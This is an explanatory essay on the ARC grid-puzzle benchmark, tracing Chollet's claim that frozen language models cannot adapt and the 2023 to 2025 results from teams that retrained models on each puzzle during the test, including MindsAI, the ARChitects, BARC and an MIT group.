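# Test-time training on the ARC puzzles and Chollet's claim that language models cannot adapt

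## Chollet's claim and the puzzles built to test it, 2019 to June 2024

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, has argued that large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reapply what they memorised in training and fail at tasks that are new to them. He designed puzzles to expose this failure, and since 2023 several teams have scored well on them by briefly retraining a language model on each puzzle before it answers. Critics think these scores refute his claim, but Chollet thinks they support it, because the models did badly until someone retrained them during the test.

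The puzzles predate the dispute over whether language models can adapt. Chollet, then at Google, published them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, when few people outside the field had heard of language models.

### What an ARC task asks for

Each puzzle, or task, gives the solver a few demonstration pairs (3.3 on average), each made up of an input grid and its correct output grid. The solver then gets a test input, occasionally two or three, and has to draw the output for each. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. In one of Chollet's examples, the input shows a diagonal line heading towards a red obstacle, and the output extends the line until it hits the obstacle and rebounds. The solver must infer the rule from the pairs, and every task is supposed to have its own rule.

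The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid as well as its colours, and an answer with even one wrong cell counts as a failure. In 2019, Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that allow two.

Chollet wanted tasks that need no schooling, so he limited them to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, how to count and compare small numbers, and elementary geometry such as symmetry or being inside a shape. ARC contains no words or arrows. What counts as core knowledge is somewhat unclear, though. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Chollet that he recognised a bouncing line partly because he had played Pong. Chollet replied that bouncing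 is basic physics, and that people learn most core knowledge from experience before age four.

Anyone can download 800 of the tasks, 400 for training and a harder 400, the public evaluation set, for testing. These tasks are a less reliable test of language models because they are stored as plain files on GitHub, a code-sharing site that developers use as a source of training data. The organisers therefore hold two further sets of 100 tasks. They show the semi-private set only to commercial models, through the companies' own interfaces, and keep the private set hidden. Scores on the three evaluation sets cannot be compared directly, but even specialists have mixed them up. In June 2024 the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt compared Greenblatt's 51% with a rival team's 34%. Melanie Mitchell explained in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the first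 score came from public tasks and the second from private ones.

Human scores vary widely depending on who is tested. Chollet and colleagues report that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set. Online workers scored lower on the public evaluation tasks. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) at New York University gave 946 of them five tasks each and found an average score of 60.2% within two attempts and 47.8% on the first. About a quarter of the workers dropped out early, so the two-attempt average could lie anywhere from 52.4% to 65.4%. A third of the workers solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none. Yet for all but five of the 400 tasks, at least one of the ten or so people who tried the task solved it within three attempts.

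Chollet had told Patel that average people score about 85%. The closest published figure, 83.8%, came from an earlier study of 40 tasks, all from the easier training set. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet later co-founded, uses the slogan "easy for humans, but hard for AI" on its home page. That is true in the sense that nearly every task can be solved by at least one untrained person, but the average crowd worker finds ARC fairly hard.

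### From skill to frozen models

In 2019, Chollet objected to judging machines by how well they perform one task, because developers can raise a machine's skill by writing the solution in by hand or by adding training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores every game situation developers can sample, each with the right move, and matches any new situation to the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the table would master any video game but have nothing to carry over to the next one. Chollet saw OpenAI Five, a program that beat champions at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play, as much the same thing on a larger scale. It could play with only 16 of the game's 100-odd characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

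Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it did not know in advance. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

The formal part of the paper splits a learner in two. An "intelligent system" has an internal state, and from that state it generates a "skill program", which does the actual performing. Three functions connect them, in slightly simplified form:

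- generate: system state → skill program
- perform: situation → response
- update: situation, response, feedback, system state → new system state

Chollet places intelligence in the first and third functions. The skill program is only "a frozen version of the system's task-specific capabilities", and one of his examples is a neural network whose training has ended.

By 2024 language models were the obvious candidates for that description. Chollet told Patel that such a model is a "big interpolative memory". In his account, training fills it with small reusable programs, or patterns for solving particular kinds of problem. Given a prompt, the model fetches the pattern that fits and fills in the new values. He did not mind people calling this reasoning, but he said language models hardly do a second kind, in which no stored program fits and the solver has to assemble a new one on the spot from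 pieces of old ones. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. He said models of the day could manage shifts of three or five, because those are common online, but failed at nine, although nine is no harder for anyone who knows the general method.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change in ordinary use. "The model is frozen," Chollet said, so it cannot learn during the test what a new task requires. He argued that further training beforehand enlarges the stock of programs and makes the model more useful, but "you are not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit". The stock can never be complete, because the world keeps producing situations that no model has been trained for.

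This argument has a gap. A frozen model's weights do not change, but its internal activity does, and the model can use demonstration pairs in its prompt to work out an answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. Chollet's 2019 scheme allows a skill program to have a working memory, and it classes a program that studies an ARC task and writes a solution as an intelligent system. A frozen language model with an ARC task in its prompt could be either a skill program or an intelligent system, and one has to look at results to tell which because the definitions do not settle it.

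In June 2024, language models still scored very low on ARC. OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 0% on the public tasks in 2020. Its successor GPT-4o, prompted directly, scored 9% on the public set and 5% on the semi-private one, according to Chollet and colleagues. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists Google's Gemini 1.5 at 8% and 4.5%. These scores needed explaining because leading models were getting about 95% on a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Newer reasoning models have since nearly saturated the original ARC, as *PotARCin* (2026) notes.

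Patel suggested that language models struggle with ARC because they receive each grid as a string of digits, which a person would find hard too. Chollet answered that the grids are small and easy to write out as sequences, which these models handle very well. He added that a model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks (given extra training on them) can handle small variations of those tasks. He took this to mean that the model can read a grid and store a solution program, but has difficulty when the task is unfamiliar. His argument is reasonable but not decisive, because he gave no figures and the fine-tuning may itself have taught the model to read grids that it had read badly before.

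### A narrow claim and a broad one

Chollet made two separate claims in June 2024. The narrower one is that a frozen model, prompted directly, cannot adapt to a new task. He told Patel that language models "cannot learn anything new" at inference time, the stage when people use a model after its training. The ARC Prize home page described language models as "unable to adapt to simple problems they haven't been trained on".

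Chollet's broad claim was that language models are limited as a technology because "the substrate of your model is a big parametric curve", and "all you can do with this is local generalization". By local generalisation he meant handling new examples of a kind that the training data covered densely. To get further, he said, "you have to move to a different type of model". His candidate was program synthesis, in which a computer searches through combinations of basic operations for a program that reproduces the demonstration pairs. Such a search can learn from one or two examples, but there are too many combinations to search through, so he wanted neural networks to guide it. He called language models by themselves "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and the home page carried a warning of "a dead end".

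One can accept the narrow claim and reject the broad one. When toby, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, posted the interview there, one commenter guessed that bare language models were "way off" solving ARC, while models with supporting software around them were "within spitting distance". Chollet himself was not always categorical. In 2019 he granted that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, and in the interview he agreed that language models already generalise to some degree, because they have to compress what they store.

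### What would have changed his mind

When Patel asked what it would take, Chollet said he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model is given a task that is truly novel relative to its training data and "it can actually adapt on the fly". He said he would find that impressive in any AI technique. He did not say that the model's weights must stay fixed while it adapts. He also said that a language model that scored 80% on ARC would "quite possibly" put the field on track for AGI, provided that nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the test.

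That proviso was meant to exclude brute force. Suppose a team writes hundreds of thousands of ARC-like tasks, uses software to multiply them into hundreds of millions, and trains a model on them all. Some will resemble the hidden tasks, and the model can then pass the test from memory. "With enough scale, you can always cheat," Chollet said. Patel asked how anyone could anticipate a test designed so that every puzzle is new. Chollet replied that nobody could if the benchmark were flawless, but that ARC had flaws, including some redundancy between tasks.

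Chollet accepted other aids, including a code interpreter and some training in ARC's core knowledge, though he said "surely you don't need tens of millions of tasks" for that training. He didn't specify how many tasks, between a few and tens of millions, would be too many. The question already mattered in practice because the researcher Jack Cole had trained his language model, then among the best on ARC, on millions of generated tasks and also retrained it on each test task.

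Patel believed models had already shown the required adaptation. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a prompt containing a dictionary and a grammar book of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate Kalamang. Patel said the language was not in the training data, so the model must have learned it from the prompt. Chollet first answered, "If you were right, LLMs would do really well on ARC puzzles", which are far simpler than a language. When Patel pressed him, Chollet said he would assume the model had found the template it needed in its vast training data and reused it.

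Neither answer is strong. Failure on ARC doesn't rule out an ability to learn from prompts that works for languages but not for grids. The hidden template is a conjecture that one could make about almost any success. "When they do deal with novelty, then you just call it interpolation," Patel complained later in the conversation. A forum post that mostly sides with Chollet, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, calls it very odd that a model could do the translation but not ARC, and its author was unsure which man did better in the exchange. Much of Chollet's case therefore rested on ARC, whose tasks he had designed so that no stored template would fit.

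### ARC Prize 2024

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize 2024 on 11 June, with a little over a million dollars in prize money. The largest award, initially $500,000, was for the first team to solve 85% of the 100 hidden tasks in the private evaluation set. A day later ARC Prize (2024) called the 85% target "somewhat arbitrary" and withdrew a launch-day statement that 85% matched average human performance on the public evaluation set.

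Entrants submitted their programs to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each program ran for at most 12 hours, or roughly seven minutes a task, on one Nvidia P100, a graphics processor well behind those in use at the leading laboratories. It had no internet connection, which ruled out GPT-4, Claude and every other model that runs on a company's own servers. Teams had to publish their methods to collect any prize money. The organisers wanted to prevent cheating and leaks and to reward efficiency, since a program with unlimited computing power could try everything.

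Greenblatt's system, for example, could not enter the competition. It used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 candidate programs, according to LeGris and colleagues, so it needed internet access and more than 12 hours. ARC Prize set up a second leaderboard for such systems, using the public tasks and offering no prizes, and checked its scores against the semi-private set.

Frontier models were about a thousand times larger than the one Cole had used, and Patel regretted that the main contest could not show what that size would achieve. But because the restrictions required entrants to bring a small open model, they had access to its weights and enough time, at seven minutes, to change them, which commercial interfaces rarely permit.

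## Jack Cole and MindsAI retrain a model on each puzzle, 2023 to 2024

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were changing a model's weights during the test before ARC Prize existed. In 2023 their team, MindsAI, won the ARCathon, an ARC contest run by the Swiss lab Lab42. Michael Hodel, who had written a widely used library of basic grid operations for ARC, joined them for the 2024 contest. Researchers had proposed test-time training for other problems by 2020, but Chollet and colleagues write that Cole and Osman were the first they saw use it on ARC.

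In *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) argue that deep learning needs both a neural network and an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. In their view, a finished network is only the product of the two, so testing a frozen model on ARC leaves out the optimiser, the part that did the learning. They therefore run the optimiser again on each new task.

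Cole and Osman also propose a reason why a frozen network goes wrong. In one example, the solver must find the line that crosses no other line and give its colour. Someone might first guess that the thinnest line matters, because that fits the first few examples. Cole and Osman think a network that starts with such a guess processes all the grids based on it and loses the details that would correct it. The network then has to process everything again from a better starting point, which retraining can provide. They did not look inside the model to check this. They also suggest that retraining can make a model more accurate when it finds the right rule but gets a cell or two wrong.

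### The model and its prior training

The team started from LongT5, a language model built for long texts. It has an encoder, which processes the whole text at once, and a decoder, which writes the answer one symbol at a time. Most chatbots have only a decoder, which processes each symbol using only the symbols before it, so it processes an input grid without using the output grid that follows. Cole and Osman found that decoder-only models of similar size did substantially worse, though they could not isolate the reason. Chollet and colleagues describe the team's model as a T5 from Salesforce, so the 2024 entry may have used a different model from the T5 family.

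The program writes each grid row by row, with a digit for each colour, and joins all the grids of a task into one text with labels such as "train", "test", "input" and "output". The model can therefore compare all the demonstration pairs at once. The model answers by transduction, predicting the output grid directly. The team had tried having it write programs instead, as Melanie Mitchell understood it to do in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, but got worse results.

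Before any test, the team trained the model on computer code, language exercises and many puzzles. Code helped more than the language exercises did. Software generated some of the puzzles by combining basic grid operations at random, and the model learned to name those operations as well as draw the output. In other puzzles, it had to repair a damaged symmetrical pattern or continue a pattern that grows by simple rules. In early 2024 the team added Hodel's RE-ARC, which generates new examples for the 400 public training tasks.

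Cole and Osman preferred generated puzzles whose examples gave more information than necessary. When the examples were ambiguous, the model tended to store one interpretation of the rule in its weights and apply that instead of working out the rule from the examples. The training data also included the public evaluation tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues, so only the private set gives a fair test of this model.

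### Training on a task's own examples

One of Cole and Osman's sample tasks has three demonstration pairs. Each red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners, each blue cell gains four orange cells at its sides, and cyan and magenta cells don't change.

The program sets one pair aside and treats it as the test, which gives three smaller tasks:

- A and B are the examples, and the model must produce C's output from C's input.
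- A and C are the examples, and the model must produce B's output.
- B and C are the examples, and the model must produce A's output.

A grid has eight rotations and reflections, counting the one that leaves it unchanged, and the program applies the same one to every grid in a task. The two remaining examples can come in either order. That makes 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 training items. The program can also swap the colours, and ten colours have over 3.6 million arrangements, so in practice time limits the number of training items.

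The model then trains briefly on a sample of these items before it attempts the real test input. Because the colours keep changing, it cannot do well just by memorising "red gets yellow corners". In one item green cells may get purple corners, and the model has to infer this from the two examples. Some of the smaller tasks don't give enough information to solve them. If only C contains a blue cell, A and B cannot show what should happen to it.

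During the test, the model trains only on the demonstrations that the contest gives to every solver, the same examples a person would study. The correct test output remains hidden, and the program isn't told whether its answer was right.

Cole and Osman updated all of the model's weights, mainly because this was simple and reliable. They do not say how many training steps each task received. Guillermo Barbadillo, who took second prize in 2024, writes in *Solution Summary* that he worked out the method from the team's interviews. He trained a separate copy of his own model for each of the 100 hidden tasks, giving each copy about 300 steps.

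### Predicting eight times and voting

After retraining, the team applied a procedure called AIRV, for "augment, inference, reverse augmentation, and vote". The program rotates or reflects the whole task, has the model predict the output, and turns the prediction back to the original orientation. It repeats this for other rotations and reflections and counts how often each grid comes up. If eight versions of the task yield one grid four times, another twice and two more once each, the program can submit the two most frequent grids as its two attempts.

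Cole and Osman use voting because a grid can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so wrong answers should scatter while right ones agree. This works only if the model is already fairly good. If it applies the same wrong rule each time, the wrong grid wins the vote. Program synthesis has an advantage here because one can check a program against the demonstration pairs, which isn't possible with an output grid alone.

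### How much each step added

Cole and Osman tested three sizes of LongT5 on the private evaluation set, allowing two attempts per test input. Each run had two hours on a P100 processor, a sixth of the time the 2024 contest allowed, which came to 72 seconds per task. They trained the small and large models on about a tenth of the data.

| Model | Direct prediction | With AIRV | With test-time training and AIRV |
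|---|---|---|---|
| Small, partly trained | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base, fully trained | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large, partly trained | 10% | 18% | 26% |

The team describes the gains as boosts of 260% and 300%, but these figures are ratios of the new score to the old one. AIRV raised the base model's score from 5% to 13%, a gain of 8 percentage points, and test-time training raised it to 39%, a gain of another 26. Part of the first gain may come from beam search, a method that keeps several partly written answers under consideration, which the team switched on along with AIRV. The team reports no run with test-time training alone, so its effect without voting is unknown.

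On 100 tasks, the difference between 5% and 10% could easily be chance, but the rise from 13% to 39% is far too large for that. Barbadillo also saw a similar gain in one of his models, from a different family, which solved 11 private tasks without test-time training and 33 with it.

The large model did better than the base model before test-time training but much worse after it. Cole and Osman conclude that long prior training on puzzles helps mainly by making a model easier to retrain. That is plausible, but they did not compare two models of the same size with different amounts of prior training. A large model also retrains more slowly, which matters when it has 72 seconds. They reply that the base model gained proportionally more than even the small model, which retrains fastest. But the small model went from five tasks to twelve, too few to settle the matter.

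### From 33% to 55.5%, without a prize

Chollet and colleagues put the team's private-set score at 33% at the end of 2023. Mitchell gives 34%, and by June 2024 Patel was quoting 35%. In July, ARC Prize announced in *Community Newsletter 3* that the team had reached 41%, the first score above 40%. Mitchell reported 43% later that summer, and at the end of August ARC Prize congratulated the team in *Community Newsletter 6* (2024) on its third record in a row. When the contest closed in November, MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%.

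Cole and Osman later claimed 58% for 2024, from a version with "more optimizations and extended ARC training". They don't say when they ran it or how much each change contributed to the gain over the 39% in their table. Mitchell thought the earlier rise, from 34% to 43%, came largely from more computing power. All these scores come from the same 100 tasks, and ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged some risk that entrants had overfitted to them after roughly 10,000 submissions over the years.

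The team chose not to publish its 2024 code, so it could not win a prize. The $25,000 for first place went to a team that scored 53.5%. Osman later said that the money did not justify giving away the full pipeline. ARC Prize conceded that its incentives were "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups. By March 2025 MindsAI had become part of Tufa Labs, a research company in Zurich, according to the podcast episode *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).

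The secrecy ended with the following year's contest. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that MindsAI placed third, with 12.64% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and that all the winners published their solutions.

### Patel puts the result to Chollet

In the June 2024 interview, Patel offered Cole's result as a counterexample. Cole's model had scored 35% with only 240 million parameters. Patel thought this put language models within the range of human ability and suggested that they would soon master ARC.

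Chollet agreed that the method was the best so far, but he noted that the team had to train its model on "millions of generated ARC tasks" and said that a five-year-old who had never seen such a puzzle would do much better. He also said that the score depended on retraining the model for each task: "If you don't do that, you get like 1-2%, something completely negligible." In his view, Cole had supplied what frozen models lack, which he called "active inference", and it was "working extremely well, actually".

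Chollet gave no source for the 1% to 2%, and the team's table lists higher scores for the fully trained model without test-time training, at 5% by direct prediction and 13% with voting. He may have had an earlier version of the model in mind. Chollet and colleagues later wrote that no frozen model predicting grids directly had scored above 11%, but the table lists two that scored 13% and 18%. Still, two thirds of the base model's 39% came from test-time training, so Chollet was right that most of the performance depended on it.

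His first point is harder to assess. If the model had memorised solutions to the hidden tasks from its millions of puzzles, it should have done well without retraining, and it did not. But the retraining may have relied mostly on what the model had learned from those puzzles. Cole and Osman call heavy prior training on puzzles "indispensable" for their best scores. They do not give the total number of puzzles for 2024. The puzzle collection on Hugging Face's *Jack Cole* page had 72.3 million rows by November 2025, a year after the contest, though several rows may share the same rule.

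Patel replied that many people who believed in scaling already accepted the need for some adaptation during use, and expected it to be a fairly simple addition to a large model. Chollet objected to treating adaptation as an addition, saying, "It is everything." He and Patel agreed that Cole's method worked, but disagreed about whether its success came from the language model or from what Cole had added to it.

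The team thinks its method respects the purpose of ARC. Cole and Osman deny that the prior training merely leaks solutions. They say it teaches the core knowledge that Chollet allows, along with habits that people bring to the puzzles without noticing, such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every example. They point out that program synthesis needs the same habits, which a programmer writes in by hand. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to prior preparation in itself, but it doesn't show that the model learned only general habits. Because the private tasks are secret, outsiders also cannot check how closely the generated puzzles resemble them.

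Barbadillo, who owed much of his own score to test-time training, thought it might one day win the grand prize if there were enough generated puzzles to cover the space of ARC tasks densely. But he thought nobody would learn how to reach AGI from such a win.

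## ARC Prize 2024 and the MIT experiments, November 2024

Nobody reached the 85% target in ARC Prize 2024. MindsAI was not in contention, so first place went to the ARChitects, a team of three that scored 53.5% on the private set. Chollet and colleagues list Barbadillo and an entrant named alijs next, at 40% each. The ARChitects, too, had retrained a model on each task during the test. In November, researchers at MIT published experiments that removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered.

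### How the ARChitects chose their answers

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) describe the winning approach in *Product of Experts with LLMs*. They started from an open language model with 8 billion parameters and cut its vocabulary from over 120,000 symbols to 64, so that each grid cell was always one symbol, whereas ordinary models often merge neighbouring digits. They trained it on new examples of the public training tasks. During the test, they trained it for 64 further steps on each task, which took about 51 seconds per task on a consumer graphics card.

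The team's main addition was its way of choosing between answers. A language model writes a grid one cell at a time and cannot go back, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the model may still be confident in the result. If the program rotates the task, the model has to commit itself to different cells first. The program therefore shows the model 16 augmented versions of the task and collects every grid that the model considers more than 9% likely in at least one version. It then scores each candidate under 16 fresh augmentations by multiplying the probabilities:

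score(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × P₁₆(s)

Here s is a candidate grid and Pⱼ(s) is the probability the model gives it in version j. With only two versions, a grid rated at 60% and 1% would score 0.006, while one rated at 30% both times would score 0.09. The product therefore favours grids that are plausible in every version. The two grids with the highest scores become the two attempts.

On the 400 public evaluation tasks, the model scored 18.3% before test-time training and 44.5% after it. Searching for candidate answers and scoring them raised this to 71.6%. With the same settings, the model scored 73.3% on ConceptARC, another collection of grid puzzles, so the team had not just tuned its method to the public tasks.

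Chollet and colleagues wrote that all the top entries, including the ARChitects', combined direct prediction with program synthesis, and that neither approach alone got much beyond 40%. But the ARChitects (Franzen and colleagues) describe no program synthesis in their entry. If their account is right, direct prediction alone reached 53.5% on hidden tasks.

### BARC: one model that writes programs and one that doesn't

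The contest also gave prizes for papers. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) won first prize for *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, which presents a system called BARC. They trained two copies of Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program for each task, and the other learned to predict the output grid. The MIT group then built on BARC.

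The puzzles came from 160 programs that the team wrote by hand, each containing a solution to one public training task and a generator of new input grids. OpenAI's models recombined these programs into new puzzles, and some other sources brought the collection to 400,000. At test time, BARC first samples up to 20,000 programs and keeps any that reproduce all the demonstration pairs. If none does, it uses the direct prediction.

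On the public evaluation set, the program writer solved 38% of the tasks. The direct predictor solved 43%, using test-time training and a vote-like reranking of its answers. Together they solved 56.75%. In earlier runs without test-time training, each model failed most of the tasks that the other solved, and this pattern held when the team retrained the models from different random starting points. The program writer was better at counting and at combining several steps, while the direct predictor was better at loose perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

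BARC was too slow for the contest's hardware, so the team entered a reduced version without test-time training. Its direct predictor scored 18% on the private set. This is another frozen model that exceeded the 11% ceiling Chollet and colleagues gave for such models, although it had trained on a great many generated puzzles.

Li and colleagues considered whether training on 400,000 puzzles was cheating, and answered that the real training data was the 160 handwritten programs and the rest was computation done in advance. This understates the training data, because the models that recombined the programs added knowledge of code and puzzles that was not in them. Li and colleagues say the data also helped the ARChitects' contest entry. Franzen and colleagues left such collections out for their later paper, in case some of the puzzles resembled the evaluation tasks.

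### The MIT group's method

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 600,000 generated tasks before test-time training. Some tasks came from Michael Hodel's RE-ARC, and others from 6,426 puzzle generators written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Including the puzzles from the GPT-written generators lowered the score after test-time training, so the group left them out of the final model's training data. A model's score before test-time training poorly predicted its score afterwards.

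For each test task, the program builds small practice tasks by holding out one demonstration pair at a time, as MindsAI did, and augments them to make at most 250 items. It then attaches a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and trains only the adapter while the main model stays fixed. It makes two passes through the items in batches of two, for at most 250 updates. After the model answers, the program discards the adapter, so nothing learned on one task carries over to the next.

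Training adjusts the adapter to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

Loss(θ) = Σ over d in D of [ Σ from n = 2 to K of ℓ(yₙ | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ; θ) + ℓ(y\* | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x\*; θ) ]

- θ stands for the adapter's weights.
- D is the set of practice items made from one test task, and d is a single item.
- K is the number of example pairs in the item, and xₙ and yₙ are the input and output grids of the nth pair.
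- x\* and y\* are the input and output of the held-out pair.
- ℓ(y | context; θ) measures how badly the model predicts the grid y after reading the context. For each symbol in the correct grid, it adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that symbol. A probability of 1 adds nothing, one of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one of 0.01 adds 4.6.

The second term trains the model to predict the practice test's output. The first trains it to predict the example outputs too, each from the pairs before it. The first term starts at the second pair because the model can't infer a rule before seeing an example of it.

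For the real test, the model predicts the output for the original task and for several rotated or reflected versions, each with the demonstrations in two different orders. The program undoes the rotations and reflections in the predictions, then holds two votes. The first vote keeps up to three grids from each version. If a version yields fewer than three different grids, the program builds more by combining the most common rows or columns. The second vote picks the two grids to submit from across all the versions.

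### What happened when the group removed each part

The group tested variants on 80 public tasks, 20 from each of four levels of difficulty for people. These results are for the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Variant | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| No augmentation of the practice items | 13 |
| Each pair practised alone, with no examples beside it | 18 |
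| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| No loss on the example outputs | 26 |

The group revised the paper in March 2025 and published it as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2025). In the revised text, Akyürek and colleagues give the main result as a rise from 5% to 29%, but these are numbers of tasks solved, as the chart's axis shows. The group also describes a loss of 11 as 38%, which is right for 11 out of 29. As percentages of the 80 tasks, the rise is from 6% to 36%.

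Augmentation mattered most, which is understandable when a task supplies only about three pairs. The loss of 11 tasks in the fourth row is more informative about how the method works. In that variant, the model practised turning each input into its output without seeing any other pair, so it could learn the rule only by storing it in the adapter. It did much better when it practised working out the rule from examples in the prompt. Test-time training on ARC is therefore partly training in in-context learning, so one can't treat the two as rival ways of adapting.

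The advantage of separate adapters fits Chollet's view that a system must change for each new task. Akyürek and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that a separate adapter gives each task more weights to train. Differences as small as the three-task gap in the last row could be due to chance.

### How much of the gain comes from changing the weights

On all 400 public tasks, the score of the group's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The first version of the paper gives the starting score as 18.3% in its table but 39.3% in its text. The figure in the text is almost certainly a mistake, because the table lists 39.3% for BARC's direct predictor. The ARChitects also started at 18.3%, but this is a coincidence, since they used a different model and different data.

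Changing the weights accounts for only part of the rise. Akyürek and colleagues say they added test-time training and their voting procedure together, so the 18.3% baseline apparently had neither. They do not report the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the full set with test-time training alone. Their smaller experiments and the other two teams' results give some idea of its effect.

| Model, public tasks | Neither | Test-time training only | Test-time training and voting or other selection |
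|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects, 8B | 18.3% | 44.5% | 71.6% |
| ARChitects, 3B | 14.9% | 40.9% | 61.4% |
| BARC, direct prediction, 8B | 29.1% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| MIT, 8B | 18.3% | not reported | 47.1% |
| MIT, 1B, 80 tasks | 6% | 28% | 36% |

The last row assumes that the 5-task baseline also lacked voting, which is unclear from the paper. If the baseline did include voting, the weight changes account for even more of the improvement. After test-time training, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 22 tasks without voting, 27 with a single vote and 29 with two. It would have solved 32 if the right grid had been chosen whenever it appeared among the predictions.

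In the rows with complete figures, test-time training supplies between about half and three quarters of the total gain. These shares depend somewhat on the order in which a team adds the parts. For BARC, reranking alone took the frozen model to 35.25%, and test-time training then added under 8 points, instead of the 10 it adds when applied first. Changing the weights still made a substantial difference in every experiment that measured its effect separately.

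### Adding programs

Akyürek and colleagues also applied their procedure to BARC's direct predictor and raised its score to 53.0%. They credit their separate adapters, wider range of augmentations and two-stage vote for the improvement over BARC's own test-time training. Adding BARC's program writer raised the score to 61.9%, or 62.8% in one table of the revised paper. They describe this result as matching the average person, who scored 60.2% on the same public tasks.

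The combined system scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, 15 percentage points lower than on the public set. This drop is the largest for any system on ARC Prize's public leaderboard and is hard to explain by chance. The semi-private tasks may be harder, or the system may have overfitted to the public tasks. Either way, the comparison with people holds only for the public set.

The group also found that BARC's direct predictor, which had originally solved 42.2% of the tasks that BARC's program writer could solve, solved 73.5% of them after the MIT procedure. Some increase was expected, since a model that solves more tasks will overlap more with any other solver. But Chollet had proposed program synthesis as the way past the limits of language models, and this language model solved most of the same tasks without writing a program.

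The effect of model size was less clear. Before test-time training, larger models did better. Afterwards, the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters solved the same number of the 80 tasks. If success depended mainly on how many patterns a model had stored, the 3-billion-parameter model should have kept its lead, so the tie weakly supports Chollet's view that adaptation matters more than size. But a test of 80 tasks could easily miss a real difference of a few tasks, and the 8-billion-parameter model still did better, apparently solving 36. The ARChitects' larger model also stayed ahead of their smaller one.

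### A test outside ARC

For the revised paper, Akyürek and colleagues tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, this time without first fine-tuning the model on similar tasks. The model scored 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten examples in its prompt, and 57.8% when it also trained on those ten examples. The last two figures are averages over five different selections of examples, and they varied little between selections, so the 7.3-point gain is not noise.

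The comparison is useful because the frozen and retrained models had the same ten examples. The retrained model improved more, but the frozen model still gained nearly 10 points from reading them, which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's narrow claim. He could repeat his reply about Kalamang, or say that the examples only showed the model what form the answers should take.

Test-time training raised scores by at least 5 points on nine of the 27 tasks, with some of the largest gains on tasks such as closing a sequence of brackets correctly. Scores changed by less than 2 points on thirteen tasks and fell by more than 5 on evaluating logical expressions. Sharing one adapter across tasks improved results here, although it had hurt them on ARC. Test-time training therefore has some use beyond grid puzzles, but the very large gains on ARC came with puzzle-specific preparation and augmentations.

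### The group's caveats and conclusions

Akyürek and colleagues chose their augmentations and training settings using the same 80 public tasks on which they tested the variants, and those tasks are also part of the full set of 400. They warn that this may have inflated their results. The first version of the paper gives no standard errors. The Llama models may also have seen the public tasks during their original training. The unmodified model scored 0% on the 80 tasks, which makes recall of the answers unlikely, though fine-tuning could have brought out traces of them that did not show at first. The group could not enter the main contest, because its system took about 12 hours to run 100 tasks on an A100, a much faster processor than the contest allowed.

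In the first version, the MIT group concluded that "explicit symbolic search is not the only path" to better abstract reasoning. They suggested that performance may depend on how much computation a system uses during the test, whether on programs or on neural networks. Li and colleagues objected that the MIT system scored lower without BARC's models, and that test-time training "does not fully substitute for program synthesis". That was true of the MIT system, which gained about 9 points from the program writer. But Franzen and colleagues later reached 71.6% on the same public tasks without a program writer, so the MIT group's conclusion has held up well on ARC.

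The revised version puts more emphasis on what frozen models lack, and its abstract concludes that the findings "highlight the limitations of in-context learning for novel tasks". In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, Akyürek calls test-time training "genuine learning" and "something these models can't do on their own after they are shipped". This is close to Chollet's narrow claim, though the MIT group's results count against his preference for program synthesis.

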